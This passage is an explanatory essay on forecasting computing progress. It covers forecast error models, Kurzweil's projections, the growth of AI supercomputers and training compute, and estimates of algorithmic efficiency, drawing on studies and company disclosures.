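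Errors in a forecast for τ years ahead have two sources. The shocks of τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited number m of past yearly changes, and any error in that estimate counts again in every future year, which contributes K²τ²/m. The expected squared error E² is

E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

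The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the fact that K is also an estimate.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of costs, which give 37 yearly changes. The drift was −0.50 and K was 0.24. A drift of −0.50 means that costs halved about every 17 months, close to Kurzweil's doubling time for price-performance. For a forecast 20 years ahead:

- The central forecast is that costs fall by a factor of e^(0.50 × 20) = e^10, or about 22,000.
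- The term τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8. Multiplying by 36/34 gives 32.6.
- The square root of 32.6 is 5.7, and 5.7 × 0.24 gives E = 1.37.
- Since E is in logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^1.37, or about 3.9.

A 95 percent interval for the fall in cost runs from about 1,500-fold to 330,000-fold. With a shorter record, the errors are much larger:

| Years ahead | Typical error with 37 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
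|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.9 |
| 10 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 6.4 |
| 20 | factor of 3.9 | factor of 30 |

These figures assume that shocks in different years are independent. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from many past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the 20-year interval for transistors to between roughly 560-fold and 870,000-fold. The forecast date could be about seven years early or late.

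Actual errors may be even larger. For horizons of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer data were available to test this. The study also left out 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to leave out.

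Similar forecasts from two methods add little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts from Wright's law, which links falling costs to total units produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Kurzweil's 2045 figure requires price-performance to rise about 2 × 10^11-fold in the two decades after 2024, which is more than 200,000 times the top of the wider 20-year interval for transistors. The difference between the cost of a transistor and the cost of a calculation could hardly explain a gap of that size. Because ordinary good luck along the old trend would not be enough, the trend itself would have to become steeper, which a model with constant drift does not allow. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that studies of computing over long periods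 find super-exponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

### Has the trend survived every obstacle?

Kurzweil answers doubts about the future by arguing that the trend has already continued through several technologies. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits each improved until they neared their limits, and then another technology took over. Kurzweil expected a sixth, three-dimensional molecular computing, to follow flat chips. The end of Dennard scaling supports this argument, since by Kurzweil's count price-performance still rose 11,200-fold after 2005.

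Five technologies involve only four changeovers, though. If each changeover had an even chance of arriving in time, all four would still do so one time in 16. The record also looks better because people keep plotting the quantity that continued to grow. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of choosing favourable examples, and readers of the review listed technologies that had stalled, such as passenger transport and nuclear power. They also named clock speed, which the 2005 book had charted as an exponential trend. Another reader replied that clock speed is a poor measure and that Kurzweil's argument depends on computing per dollar. That defends the main chart, but a forecaster in 2005 could not have known for sure which charts would keep rising.

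Physics also limits the energy efficiency of ordinary computing, whatever the technology. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. Zhang reports that computers would reach this limit around 2050 if their efficiency kept improving at its earlier rate. Kurzweil's threshold is 10^35 calculations per second from one year's production of hardware. At the Landauer limit, that hardware would draw about 290 terawatts if each calculation erased a single bit, which is roughly 15 times the world's present energy use.

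Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, which keeps intermediate results instead of erasing them and then runs the steps backward. In principle it needs almost no energy except to correct errors and output the final result. Researchers have demonstrated reversible circuits, but no supercomputer works this way. Reaching the 2045 threshold therefore requires a new kind of computing as well as cheaper chips.

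Past obstacles also took increasing effort to overcome. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It found that doubling chip density every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), covering an earlier version of the study, put the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry must double its research effort every ten years to maintain the doubling in chip density, and by 2045 it would need about 150 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

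Kurzweil's forecast depends on his argument that computing gets exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". Better chips do help engineers design chips, but Bloom and colleagues found, contrary to this argument, that the work became harder faster than the tools improved. They attribute the steady growth to companies' continued hiring.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that "harder" is the right word. After about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density. It is not surprising that such a large step would need about 25 times as many people. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding far more density than one in 1970 did. But a projection with a fixed doubling time depends on the effort per doubling, which has risen.

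Factories have become more expensive too. Under a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. If a factory cost $3 billion in 2005, a leading one in 2045 would cost about $3 trillion, three times what Kurzweil assumes the world will spend on computing in a year. But this extrapolation also uses a fixed doubling time and is just as sensitive to it. If the cost doubled every eight years, the 2045 factory would cost about $96 billion.

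Kurzweil can fairly claim that price-performance has doubled about every year and a half for 85 years, and that people who expected each technology's limits to end the trend were wrong. The added research effort has also been worthwhile, since an 18-fold increase in researchers produced a more than millionfold increase in density. Critics can claim that the growth depended on an ever larger supply of people and money, and that a steady 16-month doubling, even if it lasts, would not reach Kurzweil's own threshold until the 2070s. Reaching it sooner would require the doubling time to shrink, perhaps because AI systems take over enough chip research that the effort can grow without more people.

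## AI supercomputers that double every nine months

A Moore's-law doubling time has underestimated the growth of the machines that train AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that their theoretical speed has doubled about every nine months since 2019. At that rate, speed increases about 60-fold in four and a half years, compared with less than fivefold at a 24-month doubling time. The top TOP500 score only doubled over a similar period, between June 2022 and November 2026.

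### How the study measured growth

Companies rarely submit AI supercomputers to the TOP500, so Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and found about 500. Each had to use chips suited to training AI, stand on a single campus, and be at least one percent as fast as the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. The growth rates come from the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

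Speed here means the chipmaker's advertised 16-bit peak performance for one chip multiplied by the number of chips, a figure that requires no benchmark.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 | 18 months |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 | 18 months |
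| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 | 13 months |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 | 12 months |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 | 28 months |

The intervals do not cover every source of error. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data include only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They also found several large machines from 2017 and 2018 that lay well above the later trend, but left them out of the fit because their data for those years were too sparse.

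The record for the single fastest machine has grown less steadily than the fitted line. In June 2019 Oak Ridge's Summit led with a 16-bit peak of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOPS. Five years later a Meta cluster led with 2.43 × 10^19, seven times as fast, so the record had doubled only every 21 months on average. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, had reached 1.98 × 10^20, an eightfold increase in nine months. A forecaster who followed only the record would have estimated a doubling time close to Moore's law in mid-2024, and would have badly underestimated the growth that followed.

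### Spending and better chips

A machine's speed is the money spent on its hardware multiplied by the speed each dollar buys. Speed grew 2.5 times a year and cost 1.9 times, so speed per dollar grew 2.5/1.9 = 1.32 times a year. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, slower than either common version of Moore's law. Over four and a half years, the period since Frontier's debut, these rates compound as follows:

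| Measure | Growth in four and a half years |
|---|---|
| Top HPL score, June 2022 to November 2026 | 2.0 times |
| Any quantity with a 24-month doubling time | 4.8 times |
| AI supercomputers, at 2.5 times a year | 62 times |
| Their hardware cost, at 1.9 times a year | 18 times |
| Their speed per dollar, at 1.32 times a year | 3.4 times |

With a constant budget, the fastest AI machines would have become only 3.4 times as fast, less than a 24-month doubling time predicts. Rising spending accounted for about 70 percent of the doublings in speed. The cost figures are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of them to be within a factor of three of the true cost. But even if speed grew at the top of its interval and cost at the bottom of its own, spending would still account for almost 60 percent of the doublings.

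Electricity divides the growth in much the same way. Power doubled every year, while speed per watt took more than two years to double.

Governments did not increase their supercomputer budgets as quickly as companies did. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, while the hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. The performance of the fastest company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the fastest public ones. National laboratories have no source of income comparable to the cycle Pilz and colleagues describe, in which investment paid for larger machines, the machines produced more capable AI, and its users attracted more investment.

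Part of the gap between AI machines and the TOP500 also comes from rating AI machines on 16-bit arithmetic and the TOP500 on 64-bit. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is about three times Frontier's for roughly the same price, but its score on HPL, the TOP500's 64-bit benchmark, is only 1.6 times Frontier's first score.

### Continuing the curve past 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus to June 2030. The last three rows below continue from there at the same yearly rates:

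| June of | 16-bit speed (FLOPS) | Chips | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 300,000 | $14 billion | 600 megawatts |
| 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 500,000 | $25 billion | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 800,000 | $50 billion | 2 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 million | $200 billion | 9 gigawatts |
| 2034 | 8 × 10^23 | 13 million | $2.6 trillion | 144 gigawatts |
| 2040 | 2 × 10^26 | 220 million | $123 trillion | 9,200 gigawatts |
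| 2045 | 2 × 10^28 | 2.3 billion | $3,000 trillion | 295,000 gigawatts |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an average of 114 gigawatts. The projected supercomputer alone would draw that much by early 2034. Its hardware would cost roughly $120 trillion in 2040, about as much as the world now produces in a year, and about 25 times that in 2045.

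Growth must therefore slow well before 2040. If the budget stayed at $200 billion from 2030, machines would get faster only through gains in speed per dollar, and the 2040 machine would be about 16 times as fast as the 2030 machine, rather than the 9,500 times shown in the table. The year in which spending levels off would affect the result far more than any plausible change in the rate at which chips improve.

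Pilz and colleagues did not extend their projection that far, and they examined whether each trend could last even until 2030. They judged two million chips feasible because they expected annual production by then to be between 7.4 million and 144 million. They thought $200 billion was compatible with spending plans companies had already announced. They were more worried about needing nine gigawatts of power, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

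### Ahead of schedule in 2026

The largest machines have so far outgrown the projection. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains the study's data set, measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed. The projection for June 2026 was 500,000 H100 equivalents, but Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio already had about 760,000 at the end of May.

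Colossus 2 then took the lead. In August, Epoch AI estimated its computing power at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, its computing hardware's power capacity at 946 megawatts, and its cost at $35.8 billion. It had reached the speed projected for June 2027 almost a year early. The projected hardware cost for that date was $25 billion, and adding the roughly $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues allow for buildings brings the total to $35 billion. The price per unit of speed was therefore close to what they expected, and the machine came early because its owner spent the money sooner.

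By late November 2026, Colossus 2, the largest AI machine, had grown to 1.475 million H100 equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. If its chips, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, its 16-bit peak is about 1.5 zettaFLOPS. That is about 100 times the 14.4 exaFLOPS of Frontier, the largest AI machine in mid-2022. The fitted rate of 2.5 times a year would have produced about a 60-fold increase.

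Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for a single site had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That figure is based on only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. A site may also run many separate jobs, so the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest single machine for training.

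Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power grows by seven tenths of a doubling in the time that computing capacity doubles, so extra electricity still accounts for about 70 percent of the growth, similar to spending's share in the earlier data.

The next few record-holders are already under construction, so a short forecast does not need a trend line. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two very large sites would return growth to the trend. One of them, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have about 3.5 million H100 equivalents. At the end of October Epoch AI cut its estimate for the finished Cedar Rapids site to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The seven-month trend would require about 4.6 million by November 2027.

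Sales of AI chips show an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, though these may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which included the surge of 2023, found that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. A forecaster who used that faster rate for a five-year projection would expect four times as much growth as one who used 2.5.

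### Electricity, packaging and borrowing

The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at 2,263 megawatts when it is complete in the second quarter of 2028. With about 20 percent more for cooling and other equipment, the site would need 2.7 gigawatts, above the 2 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues projected for that year. Power would then have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 gigawatts by mid-2030. A 9-gigawatt machine would use over two fifths of the combined 20.4-gigawatt capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026.

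Developers have gone from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, so sites missing from the list of current projects could still open before 2030. Connecting them to the grid may take longer than building them. The IEA names slow grid connections as a limit on growth, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished part. It also notes that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply.

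Some companies have avoided the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that electricity was less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people thought. However, turbines also have to be manufactured, and the IEA counts power equipment among the shortages.

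A company can also divide the work among several sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, a year before the projected single machine, but spread over seven American sites. In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a 10-gigawatt training run could use about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. If such training becomes normal, the largest machine could stop growing while the computing power used to train the largest AI model continues to rise. A projection for one machine would then miss most of the growth, much as the HPL record now leaves out the AI clusters.

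Money is the other limit, and it became more visible in 2026. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter, twice its earlier share. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings, new shares or debt. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that the complexity of AI financing made trouble at one borrower more likely to spread to others.

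Lenders had not stopped the expansion by then. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied the AI company Anthropic and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But a company cannot borrow ahead of its income indefinitely, and its income has little time to catch up when costs nearly double every year.

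### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In 2018, OpenAI had reported an even faster trend that raised the same problem. In a finding quoted by AI Impacts, it said the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.43 months since 2012, based on a line of best fit. Longer runs can increase this total even if machines don't get faster. The total grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Doubling every 18 months would have increased it only 12-fold.

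Many people took this as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner than expected. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the trend could last. Computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than computation per training run, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets. *On AI and Compute* (2019), which summarised and updated this argument, estimated that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for at most another two and a half years, until about autumn 2021.

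Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* offered a pessimistic alternative to the optimistic reading of the trend. If computation had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. The growth would also end sooner, because it was more expensive. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people treat fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign for future progress. He added that the data described only the best-funded projects, so they may be a poor guide to what most researchers can do.

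*On AI and Compute* accepted that the trend would end but disputed the gloomy conclusion. It treated an AI system's capability as the product of its computation and the quality of its algorithms. If computation turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the capability is greater. Garfinkel's reading assumes that observers already know the capability fairly precisely, which the essay doubted. The essay argued that if computation passed the level of a human brain before budgets ran out, the end of the trend would matter less, because only better algorithms would still be needed.

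The 3.4-month doubling did not last. By 2022, a larger collection of more than a hundred notable AI systems showed that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. AlphaGo Zero had used about 10^23 in October 2017. That 5,000-fold rise is 12.3 doublings in 93 months, or one about every seven and a half months.

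With a 3.4-month doubling time, the same 93 months would have produced 27 doublings and a training run of about 1.7 × 10^31 operations, about 34,000 times the size of Grok 4's. Colossus 2 would take about 900 years to complete that run at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the share that Pilz and colleagues assume for training.

Carey was right that budgets could not support the old rate, but they grew far beyond the limit suggested in *On AI and Compute*, which used Google's research budget of just over $20 billion as a guide to what a company could afford. Anthropic, founded two years later, was spending on computing at nearly twice that yearly rate by late 2026. Longer training runs also contributed to the growth in training computation. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the fastest company machines, measured at their best precision, grew about 3.0 times a year, while the largest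 training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 4.2, which matches the measured yearly growth in training computation from 2018 to 2024. Run length can't keep rising at that pace for long either, since the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months.

Projections made in 2022 allowed for such limits by simulating 10,000 possible paths, each starting with a doubling time of about six months and gradually shifting toward the 20 months typical before 2010. An updated version of Carey's calculation gave three estimates of when the shift would be half complete: eight years (the cautious case, weighted at 75 percent), 12 years (20 percent) and 18 years (5 percent). In the median result, the doubling time lengthened from about six and a half months in the late 2020s to almost ten in the 2030s. That lowered the figure for 2040 by a factor of about 300 compared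 with a constant six-month doubling from 2025.

For 2025, those simulations gave a median of 8 × 10^25 operations for the largest training run, with a 95 percent range from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4's training run used more than three times the upper limit of that range. The projection that allowed for a slowdown was therefore too low, though still much closer than the 3.4-month trend.

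## AI progress that hardware counts miss

The size of a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting AI model is. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26, and some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Better methods can let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a projection of hardware alone leaves those improvements out.

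### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given result. If an old method needed 10^26 operations to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2 × 10^25, efficiency has risen fivefold. Researchers combine efficiency with hardware in a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is the number of operations in a training run, and A is the efficiency of its methods compared with those of a chosen base year. A run of 10^25 operations with A = 5 produces as capable a model as 5 × 10^25 operations would have produced with the base year's methods. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

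log₂ E = log₂ C + log₂ A

Doublings of hardware and doublings of efficiency therefore add up, which makes it possible to say what share of the growth each one supplies.

### An estimate of sixfold a year

Measuring A over several years is difficult because AI tests go out of date. A test that separated the models of 2020 is too easy for those of 2025, and the older models would score near zero on a newer one. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on one scale. Their formula for a model's expected score on a test is

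score = σ(α × (c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If models 1 and 2 have both taken an old test, and models 2 and 3 have both taken a new one, the formula can compare models 1 and 3 although they have no test in common. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities uses the same method, which tolerates many missing results, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

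A gain in capability can be converted into a gain in efficiency. Suppose that doubling the computation, with the methods unchanged, raises capability by k points. If a newer model scores g points above an older one that used the same computation, matching the newer model with the older methods would have taken g/k extra doublings, so A has grown by a factor of 2^(g/k).

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 operations one year takes about 1.7 × 10^25 the next and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

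*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed at a fourfold gain a year, and a study of open-model prices estimated a gain of about threefold a year.

All such estimates depend on uncertain inputs, including the capability scores. Epoch AI's index, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An error in k matters more, because k is in the exponent. If each doubling of computation adds 20 percent more capability than assumed, an estimated sixfold gain shrinks to 6^(1/1.2), or about 4.5-fold. Most laboratories also keep their training computation secret, so outside researchers have to estimate C.

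### Hardware's share of the growth

If hardware doubles every 24 months, it supplies half a doubling a year. Efficiency that grows sixfold a year supplies log₂ 6, or about 2.585 doublings. Effective compute then doubles 3.085 times a year, and hardware's share of the growth is 0.5/3.085, or about a sixth. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates of efficiency growth:

| Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time of effective compute | Growth in four and a half years | Hardware's share of the doublings |
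|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 4.8 times | 100 percent |
| 3 times | 5.8 months | about 670 times | 24 percent |
| 4 times | 4.8 months | about 2,400 times | 20 percent |
| 6 times | 3.9 months | about 15,000 times | 16 percent |

Even with the lowest of these estimates, a forecaster who counts only hardware misses three quarters of the doublings. But including efficiency adds a second uncertain growth rate. Over four and a half years, sixfold annual efficiency growth gives a result 23 times as large as threefold growth does, and that factor is almost five times the hardware's entire contribution.

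Hardware's share is larger for companies whose purchases expand their computing power faster than Moore's law would. If we replace the 24-month doubling with the 2.5-fold yearly growth of AI supercomputers, hardware supplies about a third of the total growth.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that some of that year's models had used clearly less than 10^26 operations in training, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

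In 2026, the largest AI machine, Colossus 2, could perform 10^26 operations in about two days at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, while Frontier would need almost three years at its first HPL score. The size of the largest machine is therefore a poor guide to how much computation went into a particular model.

The disclosure gives only a ceiling for most of the models, not exact figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate an efficiency gain from it. The total does include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, but a reply there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the newest and strongest models to have used more. In early 2025, Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below 10^26 operations and said that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), though models can be much bigger than that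 one and still stay under 10^26.

If outside estimates of C are too high, estimates of A will also be off. A constant error cancels out of the growth rate. But if the overestimate grew from nothing to a factor of three over two years, the true yearly efficiency gain would be √3 times the estimated one, or about tenfold instead of sixfold.

Regulators face the same problem as forecasters. Anthropic supported 10^26 operations as the starting point for California's frontier AI law, but McCandlish warned that this threshold alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25. Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

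### OpenAI's loss curve

A second disclosure came from OpenAI in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use this measure to compare their progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

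METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, analysed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell about 2 percent a year before the break and 14 percent a year after it.

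Such an acceleration is surprising because of the usual relation between loss and effective compute:

L = L₀ + b × E^(−s)

Here L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and b and s are positive constants. If E grows exponentially at a rate g, the loss falls at the rate

−dL/dt = s × g × (L − L₀)

The last factor shrinks as the model improves, so the loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows at a steady rate. If the constants stay the same, g must rise more than sevenfold for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

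The growth rate before the break may have been very low. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs all at once. If so, the steep growth after the break reflects a company catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older.

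The measurements could also be wrong. Mowshowitz relayed a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, which affects the average loss per piece. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that, but too few models have been released since February 2026 to tell from a line through them whether he is right.

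Loss also fails to reflect gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

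The date of the acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's loss was still nearly flat in April 2024 and stayed that way for almost two more years.

### Why the two factors do not simply multiply

The formula E = C × A treats hardware and efficiency as independent, but researchers need computation to find better algorithms. They have many ideas, most of which fail, and testing each one means training a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

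rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the computation for experiments were halved and labour stayed the same, progress would run at 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its former speed. Efficiency that had been growing sixfold a year would grow about 3.7-fold a year. The exponents are assumptions, and AI systems that do research add to the labour term. But if the model is even roughly right, some of the gain credited to algorithms would not have happened without more hardware. Hardware's one-sixth share of the doublings in the worked example therefore does not predict what would happen if hardware stopped improving.

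Some algorithms also save more computation in larger training runs. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × C^(−s) with an old method and as b × C^(−r) with a new one, where r is larger than s. To match the new method's result at C operations, the old one needs (a/b)^(1/s) × C^(r/s) operations. Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

A(C) = (a/b)^(1/s) × C^(r/s − 1)

The gain now depends on C. If r is 20 percent larger than s, every thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.2, or about four. The same algorithm would then give a company that trains with 10^25 operations about four times the gain it gives a university group that uses 10^22.

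An earlier study estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of that period in small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements described in other studies added less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind current language models. Including this switch, the group could explain a 6,930-fold gain. Because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, progress was far slower for people training small models than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

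Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They trained models with each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the estimates of three- to sixfold, although publicly known methods may also lag behind those companies keep to themselves. About two thirds of the doublings in efficiency came from data, which most people would not call an algorithm.

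A forecaster who multiplies past efficiency growth by a new hardware trend may therefore count some hardware growth twice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. But if the company uses its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The larger figure is right only if computation keeps growing. Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice, because companies probably compare methods every few months, and computation grows little in that time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes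 the effect as only weak evidence against projecting past rates forward.

Efficiency figures for language models also apply only to language models. Physics simulations have their own history of better methods. Many of them solve for a quantity such as pressure or gravitational potential on a cubic grid with n points along each side. Direct elimination takes on the order of n^7 operations, while the multigrid method, which alternates between coarse and fine versions of the grid, takes on the order of n^3. For n = 64, multigrid needs about 17 million times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. But multigrid already does only a fixed amount of work per grid point, and every point needs some work, so no later method can repeat a gain of that size. A weather centre that assumed sixfold yearly growth in efficiency because language models had achieved it would badly overestimate how much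 its forecasts would improve.

The TOP500's rules forbid methods that solve HPL's equations in fewer operations than the standard count, so the ranking excludes gains from such algorithms by design.

### Cotra's forecast with three terms

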